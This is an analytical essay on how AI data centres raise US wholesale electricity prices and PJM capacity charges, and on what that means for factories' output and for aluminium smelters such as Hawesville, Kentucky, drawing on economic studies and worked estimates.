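Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimate that by 2025 data centres had raised wholesale electricity prices by 6.9 per cent nationally and by 15.0 per cent in northern Virginia. In their preferred scenario, the national effect reaches 12.3 per cent by 2028. If power would otherwise cost $50 per megawatt-hour, the 2025 increases come to about $3.50 nationally and $7.50 in northern Virginia, and the 2028 national increase to about $6.

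The economists first work out what each coal, gas or oil unit spends to generate one more megawatt-hour:

marginal cost = fuel burned per MWh × fuel price + other running costs + pollution permits

For every hour, the model meets demand with the cheapest generating units first, as a grid operator would. It is then run again without the data centres' demand, and the prices from the two runs are compared. The result depends on which units the extra demand brings into use. In 2025 the average gas unit had a marginal cost of $47 per megawatt-hour and the average oil unit $356.

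The first version of the paper, from March 2026, gave quite different estimates, with an increase of 2 to 6 per cent so far and 20 to 50 per cent by 2028. In that version Kay and colleagues kept the flows of power between regions fixed, so plants in each region had to generate any extra power used there. The October version lets 23 regions trade until the lines between them are full, so cheap idle plants in one region can supply another where power is scarce. This probably explains much of the lower forecast for 2028, because imports prevent the extreme prices that a local shortage would cause. Trade also spreads the increase to regions with few data centres.

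Roughly half of the extra money generators receive goes to plants that would have run anyway and whose costs have not changed. In the March version, the share was 37 per cent, or $12.6 billion out of $34.4 billion between 2021 and the third quarter of 2025. More than half of that $12.6 billion arose in areas served by traditional monopoly utilities. Regulators there base rates on cost, so the money should eventually return to customers, whereas generators that sell in a competitive market keep it.

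The number of data centres in a region does not reliably indicate how much they have raised its electricity prices. In the March version, Texas had the second-largest concentration of data centres, yet they had added less than $1 per megawatt-hour to its wholesale price, probably because developers there had built new power stations faster than anywhere else in the country. The increase was about $4 in the Pacific Northwest and about $5 in the region that includes Virginia. But the US Energy Information Administration projects that data centres could raise wholesale prices in Texas by nearly 80 per cent by 2027 if demand is high, according to *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026).

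These estimates rest partly on guesswork, because about a third of the data centres in the March version had no published power capacity and none had published how much of their capacity they used. The simulated output of individual generators matched their real output only moderately well from hour to hour (a correlation of 0.63), but better over a whole year (0.86).

A larger problem is that the comparison for past years assumes the same power stations would exist with or without data centres. Without data centres, developers would probably have built fewer plants and closed more old ones, so prices would not have been as low as modelled. The estimates therefore measure the short-term effect on prices better than the permanent one. They also cover only the energy part of the bill, not capacity charges, which have risen much faster.

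Data centres used about 224 TWh in 2025, adding 5.6 per cent to the demand from all other users. If this raised prices by 6.9 per cent, the average elasticity of supply was about 0.8.

### The effect on retail rates

Studies of retail prices have found much less harm. According to *AI for AI* (2026), Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that from 2019 to 2024, inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where electricity use grew most and generally rose where it shrank. But cheap power can attract data centres and factories, so this pattern does not prove that growing demand lowers prices.

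*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) tries to isolate the effect of data centres on electricity prices in 48 states from 2015 to 2024. Data centres need fibre-optic cables, which often run along interstate highways, so the researchers used the length of highway planned for each state in 1947 to predict where data centres would be built. Electricity prices decades later could not have influenced the 1947 plan. Highways also affect population and economic output, so the researchers adjusted for both.

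The study estimates that household rates fell by 3.5 per cent for each doubling of data-centre capacity, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 to 12.1 per cent. However, the reported elasticity of −0.035 means a fall of about 2.4 per cent per doubling. The effect is half as large for 2019 to 2024 alone, and a comparison of year-to-year changes shows no effect, which the researchers take as a sign that the savings need time to appear. The study is good evidence that data centres did not raise household rates on average before 2025, but weaker evidence that they lowered them.

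The explanation is the spreading of fixed costs. Kay and colleagues derive conditions under which growing demand lowers retail rates, and Watten and colleagues set out their own. If companies can build new plants freely, the average price falls when

average price > cost of generating the extra electricity + cost of the new capacity it requires

In one example, generating another kilowatt-hour in the north-eastern United States costs about 4 cents. New gas-fired capacity adds a little less than 4 cents, even after a 60 per cent rise in construction costs. Customers there paid more than 10 cents per kilowatt-hour on average, so a new customer paying a typical rate would bring in more revenue than it cost to serve.

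Factories have less to gain because US industry pays roughly 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, about the same as the extra cost in this example. Industry's price is low partly because large users connect at high voltage and contribute little to the cost of neighbourhood lines. The table shows how the same data centre could lower a household's rate and raise a factory's, assuming that wholesale prices rise by 7 per cent and grid costs per megawatt-hour fall by 5 per cent.

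| Per MWh | Household | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale power, before | $50 | $50 |
| Grid costs, before | $110 | $30 |
| Change in wholesale power | +$3.50 | +$3.50 |
| Change in grid costs | −$5.50 | −$1.50 |
| Change in the total | −1.3% | +2.5% |

Watten and colleagues found much smaller price reductions for industrial and commercial customers than for households, and concluded that households had received most of the savings. These figures may not reflect what factories pay. Official statistics count data centres as industrial or commercial customers, so a data centre on a cheap contract lowers the average price for its group even if no factory pays less. The study also leaves out the customers most exposed to wholesale prices, those who buy their power and its delivery from separate companies, as many factories do in Ohio and Pennsylvania.

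One of the study's side results fits the Dallas Fed's finding on trade. When businesses in neighbouring states used 10 per cent more electricity, a state's own businesses paid about 0.6 per cent more, while its households paid less. This is only a correlation, and the researchers have no clear explanation for it.

The retail data end in 2024, just before the largest increases in PJM's capacity price reached customers. Until then, rates in Virginia had risen about as fast as the national average. Household prices there have since risen by more than 13 per cent in a year, according to *Data centers were actually making electricity costs cheaper* (Rogelberg, 2026).

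Watten and colleagues warn that the shortages of turbines and transformers, and tariffs on solar panels, could reverse their result. Watten told Rogelberg that a slump in AI could also reverse it if utilities have already built for data centres that never arrive. In the example above, a utility that spent the extra $60 million a year but sold no additional electricity would have to charge $36 per megawatt-hour for the grid instead of $30.

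### Forecasts to 2030

In *Power Hungry*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) forecast a modest increase in electricity prices. They used a computable general equilibrium model, which represents whole economies and adjusts prices until supply equals demand in every market. In the model, they raised the information technology sector's productivity until its growth matched forecasts that data centres' power demand would rise, in the United States by 22 per cent a year between 2024 and 2030.

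With subsidies for renewable energy and no limits on construction, the AI boom raises US electricity prices by only 0.9 per cent. It raises them by 8.6 per cent if renewable capacity grows no faster than in the past five years and companies invest less in power lines. Most of the difference therefore comes from how much renewable capacity and how many power lines companies can build.

These results are reassuring because the assumed boom is so large. Growth of 22 per cent a year more than triples demand in six years, whereas the IEA's forecast for US data centres implies about 14 per cent a year from 2025. But this kind of model is poorly suited to the few hours a year when a grid almost runs out of power, and those hours strongly affect factories' bills in PJM. Rogelberg reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs forecasts a faster rise, with AI adding 6 per cent to electricity costs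 between 2026 and 2027 and another 3 per cent by 2028.

### Capacity charges in PJM

PJM sets its capacity price by auction for each year from June to May. The table gives the main price for selected years, taken from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), and the approximate yearly cost to a factory for each megawatt it uses at peak.

| Year | Price per MW per day | Yearly cost per MW | Total for all of PJM |
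|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | $164.77 | $60,100 | $10.9 billion |
| 2024–25 | $28.92 | $10,600 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 | $98,500 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 | $120,100 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 | $121,700 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028–29 | $325.00 | $118,600 | $16.4 billion |

The price rose more than elevenfold in two years, but from an unusually low $28.92 in 2024–25. It averaged $85 over the seven years ending in 2024–25. The current price is about four times that average and twice the 2018–19 price. Total payments grew by less than the main price because some parts of PJM were already paying more than $28.92.

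Between 2024–25 and 2026–27, the increase added $12.50 per megawatt-hour for a plant that runs around the clock and $37.50 for one that runs eight hours a day. Both are far larger than the $3.50 that the Dallas Fed study implies for wholesale energy. Some factories pay less because they have long-term contracts or generate their own power.

The latest completed auction, in July 2026, set the price for 2028–29 at $325, the maximum regulators allowed. PJM estimates that without the cap the price would have been $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 around Chicago, and total payments would have been $13.3 billion higher. The cap has therefore saved factories a lot of money, but the auction still fell 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM needs to meet its reliability standard.

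New and upgraded power stations contributed only 525 megawatts to that auction, less than 0.4 per cent of the total. After two years of very high prices, this is strong evidence that supply responds slowly, though not that it can never respond. PJM usually holds these auctions at least three years before the power is due, but it held this one about 23 months ahead, which is too little time to build a gas plant. PJM also acknowledges that a price cap can discourage investment.

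The next auction, for 2029–30, is due in December 2026. PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) gives a price cap of $337.83, a floor of $181.91, and a forecast of peak demand 3.6 per cent higher than the forecast for the last auction. Even if the price fell to the floor, it would be more than six times the price in 2024–25.

### What factories have paid

In its July 2026 investigation, which Inside Retail reprinted, Reuters compared official electricity prices in December 2025 with those a year earlier.

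| | Industrial customers | Households |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | +31% | +14% |
| Ohio | +26% | +9% |
| United States | +7% | not given |

Factories pay lower rates than households, so the same dollar increase raises their rates by a larger percentage. Capacity charges also make up about 10 per cent of a household's bill but up to three times that share of a manufacturer's, according to the companies, lawyers and energy experts Reuters interviewed.

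Capacity charges explain only part of the increase in these two states. Between the two Decembers, PJM's capacity price rose by $241 per megawatt per day. That adds $10 per megawatt-hour for a plant running continuously and $20 for one whose average use is half its peak. If power had cost $80 per megawatt-hour beforehand, a 31 per cent increase would be about $25. Fuel, network charges or an unusual month probably account for the rest.

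The companies that Reuters interviewed had large increases. Belden Brick's electricity costs rose by 90 per cent in a year, mainly because its capacity charge went up by $10,400 a month. If that charge caused at least half of the increase, its total electricity bill rose by at most about $250,000 a year. Plaskolite's yearly capacity charges across its plants in Pennsylvania and Ohio rose from $200,000 to $1.2 million. Inside Retail does not give either company's sales, so it is hard to know how serious these increases are for each business as a whole.

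Belden's charge rose about sevenfold and Plaskolite's sixfold, both smaller increases than the rise in the main PJM price. The two companies may have started with higher local prices, had fixed-price contracts that delayed some of the increase, or had lower demand during the hours that set the charge.

Later auction results suggest that the steepest increases are over. The capacity price rose by 22 per cent in June 2026, will rise by 1 per cent in June 2027 and will fall by 2.5 per cent in June 2028. Industrial prices in Pennsylvania and Ohio should therefore rise more slowly, unless energy or network charges start rising faster. But factories will keep paying about $120,000 a year in capacity charges for each megawatt until at least May 2029.

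### How much of the increase is due to data centres

PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in capacity charges from the last four auctions to data centres. In the latest auction, it put their share at $6.3 billion, or 38 per cent of the total (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*).

The research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells data on power stations and data centres, puts more of the blame on PJM. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimated that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. That would be about 39 per cent of total capacity charges for 2025–26 and 2026–27, if all of it came through those charges.

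Both estimates could be right, because when the supply curve is steep, a price increase can't be divided neatly between its causes. For example, a region that needs 100 gigawatts of capacity and has 106 would still have enough if data centres added 4 gigawatts of demand, or if a new accounting method credited its existing plants with 4 gigawatts less. If both happened, the region would be 2 gigawatts short and the price would jump to the cap. An analyst would then attribute the whole jump to whichever change they removed from the calculation. PJM did introduce a new method of crediting power stations in 2025–26, the year the price first soared.

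Power station closures also push up prices. Coal plants offered 3,541 megawatts less in the July auction than in the previous one, mostly because their owners plan to close them. This drop accounts for more than half of the shortfall. In other regions, the main causes of higher prices have had little to do with data centres. Average rates in California rose by nearly 40 per cent between 2021 and 2024, largely because of the cost of wildfires, according to Watten and colleagues.

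A rough estimate of how much data centres add to a PJM factory's electricity bill can combine the Dallas Fed's national figure for energy with the market monitor's figure for data centres' share of capacity charges, rounded up to half. The table uses the 2026–27 capacity price, an energy price of $50 per megawatt-hour and a network charge of $100,000 per megawatt a year.

| Per MWh | Runs 24 hours a day | Runs 8 hours a day |
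|---|---|---|
| Total cost of electricity | $75.10 | $125.40 |
| Energy cost due to data centres | $3.20 | $3.20 |
| Capacity cost due to data centres | $6.90 | $20.60 |
| Increase caused by data centres | about 15% | about 23% |

In a region with no capacity market, the same method gives an increase of 5 or 6 per cent. A factory near northern Virginia's data centres would pay more than the table shows, because wholesale energy prices there have risen twice as much as the national average. The estimate for PJM would be much lower if SemiAnalysis is right that better modelling would have prevented a large part of the rise in capacity prices.

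## How much output factories lose when electricity costs more

A factory in PJM might see its electricity bill rise by 15 to 23 per cent, on a rough estimate, but its output would fall by a much smaller percentage. Most factories spend little on electricity, and they can use less of it or charge their customers more. Economists have estimated the lost output both by modelling the whole economy and by following individual factories through earlier price rises. The estimates based on individual factories are larger, probably because a factory can lose orders to a rival whose power has stayed cheap.

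### A small loss for the country, a larger one in a few states

Darmouni, Lehner and Zhang (2026), in *The Energy Cost of AI and Data Centers*, model how data centres' demand for electricity will affect the rest of the American economy by 2035. They begin with plans for 420 data centre developments totalling about 113 gigawatts. For each region, they build a supply curve from individual power plants, then add the new demand and calculate how prices and production change.

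If nobody builds new power stations, output outside the data centre industry falls by about $20 billion a year, or 0.07 per cent of GDP, according to *AI Data Centers Amplify Grid and Energy Price Risks* (2026), a summary by HEC Paris, where Darmouni teaches. Manufacturing is about a tenth of the economy, so even if factories bore the entire loss, they would produce only 0.7 per cent less. The energy industry gains about $80 billion a year, of which three-quarters goes to electricity generators and the rest to fuel suppliers.

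One reason the loss is small is that many power plants have room to produce more. Most fossil-fuel plants run at 60 to 70 per cent of their potential, according to HEC Paris' *AI boom won’t spike nation-wide energy prices*, a press release about the study. The other reason is that electricity makes up only about 2 per cent of production costs across the economy. As a rule of thumb,

lost output (%) ≈ electricity's share of costs × price rise (%)

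so a loss of 0.07 per cent corresponds to a price rise of about 3.5 per cent. Electricity's share of costs could grow as firms replace fuel-burning vehicles and heating with electric ones. If it doubled to 4 per cent, the same price rise would cost 0.14 per cent of output. The model also produces much larger losses in that case.

Two-thirds of the loss falls on Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas. Wholesale prices there rise by 20 to 40 per cent, and output falls by about 0.3 per cent of state GDP. This is less than the 0.4 to 0.8 per cent that the rule of thumb would give, because wholesale power is only part of what customers pay for. Texas loses twice as much output as Virginia and the Carolinas despite getting about 40 per cent less new demand, because the loss also depends on local spare capacity and the slope of the supply curve. But developers in Texas build power stations quickly, so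 the assumption that no new ones are built is least realistic there.

Spreading the data centres out by moving a fifth of the planned demand from other regions to New York and California would raise data centres' electricity bills by about 40 per cent. By the earlier calculation, that increase is 3 or 4 per cent of an operator's total costs, so a determined government could probably make operators move.

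### What new power stations change

If companies build enough local generation to supply the data centres, other industries lose almost no output. HEC Paris puts the cost of this generation at $300 billion with gas plants and $800 billion with renewables and storage. At $45,000 per kilowatt, the data centres would cost about $5 trillion, so the generation would add 6 to 16 per cent. Other industries' output is almost the same whether the new plants feed the public grid or supply the data centres directly.

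The choice between gas and renewables also has little effect on the average electricity price, because the last plant needed to meet demand sets the price, and that is often still an existing fossil-fuel plant. The choice matters more when gas becomes expensive, because new gas plants would leave factories more exposed to the increase than new renewables would. With gas costs 20 per cent higher, output outside the data centre industry falls by about 0.15 per cent of GDP, roughly twice the loss from data centres alone.

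### Why annual averages can mislead

The press release gives the increase in national electricity prices as 2 per cent. This figure is hard to reconcile with the regional results if the national average is weighted by consumption. Texas uses more than a tenth of the country's electricity, so a 20 per cent rise there would account for the whole national increase, without any rise in Virginia or the Carolinas. In the abstract of their August revision, Darmouni and colleagues call the increase "modest" and give no percentage.

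The Dallas Fed economists estimate that data centres had already raised wholesale prices by 6.9 per cent in 2025, with far less demand than the new study assumes for 2035. Their model runs hour by hour, while Darmouni and colleagues use annual quantities, which probably explains much of the difference. For example, a 100-megawatt plant that runs at full power for half the year and at 30 megawatts for the other half averages 65 megawatts. On annual figures, it has enough spare capacity for a data centre that needs a constant 20 megawatts, but for half the year it has none, and the extra electricity has to come from a more expensive plant.

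The annual model therefore cannot show price spikes or blackouts, and it is a poor guide to PJM's capacity charges. Darmouni and colleagues conclude that AI's electricity demand raises bigger concerns than the average price, namely a less reliable grid and greater exposure to fuel prices.

Other simplifications exaggerate the harm. In the model, data centres buy a fixed amount of power whatever the price, whereas some developers would cancel projects if prices rose far enough. The model also leaves out any productivity gains from AI.

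Lucko's *Congestion in General Equilibrium* examines two shortcuts that economists often take. One is averaging prices over a region, which hides the fact that a factory on the expensive side of a full transmission line can pay much more than the average. The other is assuming that existing customers never cut back their electricity use, which overstates the cost of a new data centre. Both errors were large enough to matter in a three-point example based loosely on PJM.

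In a more detailed approach, Chan, Hong and Jha's *Powering Intelligence* connects an hourly model of the electricity market, including transmission limits, to a model of American commuting zones (areas within which most people both live and work). Goods are traded between zones, industries buy each other's products, and workers can move away, so more expensive power in one zone can affect a factory elsewhere that buys parts there. They estimate the added demand since 2022 from data on individual data centres completed recently or under construction. They treat productivity gains from AI separately, assigning them to the industries and places most likely to use it, wherever the data centres are. The abstract describes this design but gives no estimates.

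### How factories responded to earlier price rises

In *The U.S. Manufacturing Sector's Response to Higher Electricity Prices*, Wolverton, Shadbegian and Gray (2022) used confidential census records on American factories from 1992 to 2015, when many states began to require utilities to get a minimum share of their power from renewable sources. They matched factories in those states with similar ones elsewhere and found that the requirement raised the price factories paid for electricity by about 1.8 per cent.

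They then estimated how factories respond to electricity prices in general. A growing factory may negotiate a cheaper rate, which would make cheap power look better for output than it is. To limit this problem, they used each factory's price two years earlier, along with state and local conditions, to predict its current price. A 10 per cent increase in the electricity price reduced electricity use by 7 per cent, output by 0.8 per cent and employment by 0.7 per cent. In industries that use a lot of energy and face foreign competition, output and employment both fell by about 0.9 per cent.

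French firms responded about twice as strongly. In *The Many Channels of Firm's Adjustment to Energy Shocks*, Fontagné, Martin and Orefice (2023) followed manufacturers from 1996 to 2019. Firms' electricity contracts expired in different years and the government often changed regulated tariffs, so two firms in the same industry could face very different price changes for reasons unrelated to their sales. A 10 per cent increase in a firm's electricity price reduced its production by 1.6 per cent and its employment by 1.5 per cent.

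Export records help explain why the response was so strong. Electricity made up 2.1 per cent of the average firm's costs, so a 10 per cent increase in its price raised total costs by about 0.2 per cent. Firms raised their export prices by 0.4 per cent, more than enough to cover the extra cost, and their export volumes then fell by 2.2 per cent. French exporters therefore passed higher power costs on to customers but lost sales as a result, which complicates the premise that factories cannot pass these costs on.

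Under the national model's rule of thumb, output falls by only 0.2 per cent when a typical factory's electricity becomes 10 per cent more expensive. The American estimate is four times as large and the French one eight times as large. Much of the difference probably arises because orders move to factories in other regions, which reduces output in one place but not in the country as a whole. The factory estimates are therefore better for judging the harm to a region, while the national models are better for judging it across the country.

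The table applies both estimates to the earlier figures for how much data centres add to factories' electricity bills.

| | Added to the bill | Lost output, US estimate | Lost output, French estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, factory runs 24 hours a day | 15% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| PJM, factory runs 8 hours a day | 23% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Region with no capacity market | 5–6% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

These losses are large enough to matter to a manufacturing region but too small to eliminate most of its industry. The French figures may also be out of date. A 10 per cent increase in electricity prices reduced output by 2.8 per cent in 1996–2003 but by only 0.7 per cent in 2012–2019, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Fontagné and colleagues suggest that firms either adapted to expensive energy or closed, so the later effect may be smaller partly because only the surviving firms were counted.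 They also found that firms cut their electricity use less readily when the price increase was very large.

Two other studies found no measurable effect on output or jobs. In *Energy Tax Exemptions and Industrial Production*, Gerster and Lamp (2024) studied German factories that received a large exemption from an electricity tax. The factories used more electricity, but their output, export shares and employment did not change significantly. The exemption may simply have increased their owners' profits, so the result does not prove that more expensive electricity is harmless.

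Garcia-Appendini, Mihet and Feher (2025) studied data centres directly in *Is AI Trained on Public Money?*, using records of American businesses' revenues and employment from 2010 to 2023. They detected no local effects from the growth in data centres' electricity use. But the data end before the steep rise in PJM's capacity charges, and larger increases in demand could still harm local businesses.

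Year-to-year comparisons can also miss decisions about where to build. When electricity becomes more expensive, an owner may keep an old plant running at almost the same output but build the next one elsewhere, and that loss would take years to appear in the output figures. Kahn and Mansur (2013), in *Do local energy prices and regulation affect the geographic concentration of employment?*, found that energy-intensive industries cluster in American counties with cheap electricity.

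### Europe's energy shock

European manufacturers have faced a much larger increase in electricity prices than data centres have caused in the United States. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union lost more than three-quarters of its Russian gas imports. That year French manufacturers paid 45 per cent more for electricity and 107 per cent more for gas, according to Fontagné and colleagues.

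At first, factories coped better than many had feared. Germany's main business lobby had warned of job losses and massive damage to plants if Russian gas stopped. In the summer of 2022, industry in Germany and Belgium used about 20 per cent less gas without a significant fall in production. In a French survey, 38 per cent of manufacturers said they had changed their production methods, while only 4 per cent of plants had reduced production and 2 per cent had stopped temporarily.

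Between February 2022 and March 2026, output fell by 15.2 per cent in Germany's energy-intensive industries and by 9.5 per cent in industry as a whole, according to official figures in Clean Energy Wire's *Energy-intensive industries in Germany see 15-percent production fall*. If energy-intensive industries make up about a fifth of industrial output, output in the rest of industry fell by about 8 per cent.

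The gap of about 7 percentage points is a rough estimate of the extra damage from expensive energy. It may be too high, because steel and chemical makers also lose orders when their customers in other industries cut production, or too low, because energy costs also hurt the rest of industry. Either way, expensive energy was probably not the only cause of Germany's industrial decline, since output also fell a long way in industries that use relatively little energy.

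*The Labor Market Impact of the Energy Crisis* (Gallegos Torres and Lehr, 2025) compared German industries and workplaces by how much energy they had used before the crisis. The most exposed industries cut production considerably, but the paper found lower wages rather than a loss of employment. Employment figures alone would therefore have been a poor measure of deindustrialisation, because they would have missed this damage.

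American factories near data centres face a milder version of this shock, because data centres mainly raise the cost of electricity. Much of Europe's shock came from gas, which factories burn for heat and use as a raw material in chemicals. But American factories could lose more orders than European ones did for each per cent added to their energy bills. Many European manufacturers' closest rivals were also paying more for energy, whereas a factory in Pennsylvania may compete with American factories whose electricity prices have hardly risen.

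### Closures that the average hides

The American estimate is that output falls by 0.8 per cent when electricity becomes 10 per cent more expensive. That could mean that one factory in 125 has closed while the others carry on almost as before, as in the earlier example of the smelter.

The factory studies can miss closures because Wolverton et al. and Fontagné et al. both measure output in logarithms. A closed factory produces nothing, and zero has no logarithm, so it drops out of the calculation. The estimates therefore mostly describe plants that are still running, which may be why the American study found such a small difference between energy-intensive factories and the rest.

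Closures are most likely where electricity is a large expense. Wolverton and colleagues put electricity at 10 to 20 per cent of costs in aluminium, industrial gases and cement in 2011. At the prices assumed earlier, cement's share was only 3 per cent and aluminium's was higher. These industries are too small to affect the national average much. If every aluminium smelter in the United States closed, the value of all American factory shipments would fall by about 0.02 per cent.

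Such a closure could still do wider harm if other factories depended on the product. But a supplier's higher electricity bill usually adds little to its customers' costs. Suppose electricity is 15 per cent of the cost of making oxygen, and a steel mill spends 2 per cent of its budget on oxygen. If electricity becomes 20 per cent more expensive and the oxygen producer passes on the full increase, oxygen costs 3 per cent more and the mill's total costs rise by 0.06 per cent. Oxygen is expensive to transport, so the producer faces little competition from distant rivals and will probably stay open.

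Metals and many chemicals are easier to ship. When a domestic producer closes, its customers can usually buy from abroad at about the same price, so they suffer much less than the producer. French firms also seem to have bought more from abroad when their electricity became 10 per cent more expensive. Their imports of parts and materials rose by about 6 per cent, though the estimate is imprecise. Fontagné and colleagues think these were probably goods that take a lot of energy to make.

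Imports protect customers but not the domestic industry that used to supply them. They protect customers less when a tariff makes the foreign product expensive, when a factory needs a special alloy that few producers make, or when a war or export ban cuts off supply. In those cases, losing a small electricity-intensive industry could stop production at much larger ones.

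## When power is rationed: smelters, grid connections and cryptomining

Studies of lost output track existing factories whose electricity became more expensive. They miss factories that are never built because the local power lines are full or because no generator will fix a price for long enough to satisfy the project's lenders.

### Losing a connection costs more than a higher bill

Suppose a planned factory would sell $100 million of goods a year, make $10 million in profit and spend $2 million on electricity. A 23 per cent increase in its power bill, the larger of the earlier estimates for PJM, would cost it $460,000 a year. A three-year wait for a grid connection would cost it $30 million in profit, about the same as paying that increase for 65 years. The owner could pay six times the normal price for electricity and still break even, but utilities don't usually let customers pay to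 move up the queue.

Rationing (allocation by queue, quota or permit instead of price) also changes which factories lose out. In a hypothetical case, ten factories each use 1 TWh a year and pay $50 per megawatt-hour. The least profitable could pay up to $55 before closing, the next $65, and so on up to $145. Data centres then take 2 TWh, and supply cannot grow.

| | If the price rises | If a queue or quota decides |
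|---|---|---|
| Factories that lose their power | The two least profitable | Any two |
| Profit lost at those two | $20 million | $100 million on average |
| Price for the other eight, per MWh | $65 | $50 |
| Extra cost for the other eight | $120 million | none |

As a group, the factories lose less money under rationing, because those that keep their supply still get it cheaply. But the profit forgone on lost production is five times as large, because a queue allocates power regardless of how profitable each factory is.

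Existing factories usually keep their grid connections, and the shortage affects new applicants, most of which are data centres. Plautz (2026), in *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access*, cites a forecast by the consultancy Grid Strategies that industry will add 30 gigawatts to US power demand by 2030 and data centres about 90. A factory that applies for a connection today may have to queue behind several data centres, some of which will never open.

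### What a smelter can pay for electricity

Aluminium smelters need a very large grid connection and a low electricity price that lasts for decades. The Aluminum Association, a trade group, estimates that investors would need a 20-year contract at $40 per megawatt-hour or less to build a new American smelter or restart an idle one (Gallucci, *US aluminum producers need cheap, clean power*).

The table shows what electricity costs a smelter that uses 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, at two metal prices. The lower price, $3,150, is the world price that Century Aluminum, one of the two companies still smelting in the United States, expected for its sales in late 2026 (Johansen, 2026, *Century Aluminum Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*). The higher price, $5,300, is what American buyers were paying in February, after a 50 per cent import tariff, according to the Reuters column *Power trumps tariffs as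 another US aluminum smelter shuts* (Andy Home, 2026).

| Power price per MWh | Electricity per tonne | Share of the world price | Share of the US price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 | $490 | 16% | 9% |
| $40 | $560 | 18% | 11% |
| $55 | $770 | 24% | 15% |
| $100 | $1,400 | 44% | 26% |

Conditions are unusually good for owners of working aluminium smelters. The world price averaged $3,226 a tonne in the third quarter, 23 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Aluminium Bahrain's *3rd Quarter Results*. The company's output fell by 41 per cent, and war in the Gulf has cut supply from the region. But a smelter runs for half a century or more, and investors cannot count on the war or the tariff lasting that long.

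Alcoa's finance chief, Molly Beerman, told a conference in December 2025 that her company looks for power at $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour, while data centres pay more than $100. SAFE, an American energy policy group, estimates that a data centre can still operate normally at about $115, according to *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Beerman did not think Alcoa's existing smelters were "head-to-head competing with data centers" (S&P Global, 2026), but she expected any new smelter to struggle to compete with them.

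In an hourly wholesale market, a smelter and a data centre at the same place pay the same price for electricity. The difference in what they are willing to pay matters when the owner of a power station chooses a customer for a long contract. Few owners will promise electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour for 20 years if a technology company might offer $100. A smelter that already has a contract avoids this competition until the contract ends. New wind and solar farms sell at $50 to $60, Gallucci reports, so a smelter could not get new supply at $40 even if no data centre wanted it.

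Recent events support Beerman's view of existing plants. Century is bringing back 50,000 tonnes of annual capacity at its Mt. Holly smelter in South Carolina. Home credits this more to an extended power contract than to the tariff. Century's chief executive said that in the third quarter of 2026 all of the company's plants were back at full capacity for the first time in more than a decade. He also listed the construction of data centres and power systems among the sources of demand for aluminium.

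The decline of US aluminium smelting began long before AI. The country had 33 smelters in 1980, 25 in 2000 and four by 2025. Production fell from 3.7 million tonnes in 2000 to 670,000 in 2024. The Aluminum Association mainly blames the deregulation of electricity markets, which ended many cheap power deals. Chinese competition worsened the decline after 2001. Few smelters were left by the time AI data centres began competing for power, so the data centres mainly affect whether the industry can recover.

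### Hawesville, Kentucky

The Hawesville smelter on the Ohio River started production in 1969 and could make 252,000 tonnes a year. Century stopped production in 2022, blaming the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. It expected to restart within a year but never did. On 2 February 2026 it sold the site to an affiliate of TeraWulf, a Bitcoin miner that now develops data centres. Century received $200 million in cash and a 6.8 per cent stake in the company redeveloping the site, according to the Hancock Clarion, a local newspaper.

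TeraWulf got high-voltage lines, a working substation and about 480 megawatts of grid access in Kentucky. In July the AI company Anthropic signed a 20-year lease worth $19 billion (Skibell, *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky*, 2026). A regulator approved the power supply contract in August (TraderZeitung, *TeraWulf*, 2026). By November the engineering company Fluor had a contract to build three data centre buildings there (Seattle DJC, *Fluor to build $4B data campus*, 2026).

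The smelter stopped before the release of ChatGPT, so data centres did not close it, but they made the closure permanent by giving Century a better use for the site. It is harder to say whether it would otherwise have reopened. Home points out that even a US price $2,290 a tonne above the world price did not save it, which he takes as a sign of how fiercely technology companies compete for power.

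Restarting Hawesville would also have been expensive. Alcoa says that restarting an idle 54,000-tonne line in Indiana would cost about $100 million and take a couple of years. At the same cost per tonne, Hawesville would have needed about $470 million, while selling it brought in $200 million immediately. Century Aluminum's *Hawesville to be redeveloped into high tech campus* (2026) presents the sale alongside the company's investments in Mt. Holly and a new smelter in Oklahoma, so the company still plans to make aluminium in the United States.

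The data centre's expected electricity costs suggest that AI was only part of Hawesville's problem. In an energy plan for the state government, TeraWulf estimates that a 3 per cent tax on its electricity purchases will raise about $7 million a year. That implies an annual bill of about $233 million, or $55 per megawatt-hour if the campus always draws its full 482 megawatts. The local utility will buy this power on the regional wholesale market, where it could also have bought power for a smelter.

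At $55 per megawatt-hour, a smelter would pay $210 more per tonne of aluminium than at $40. Data centres have probably raised the market price, but not by enough to explain the $15 difference. If their effect in Kentucky matches the Dallas Fed's national estimate of 6.9 per cent, power would cost about $51 without them. Supplying Hawesville at $40 would cost a government about $53 million a year, or $88,000 for each of the 600 jobs lost in 2022.

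The grid connection was cheap for a data centre. Even if the whole $200 million paid for grid access, it came to about $420,000 per megawatt, less than 1 per cent of the $45 million per megawatt that an AI data centre costs. A developer could have paid several times as much. A smelter owner who keeps an old site for a possible restart has to turn down such offers every year.

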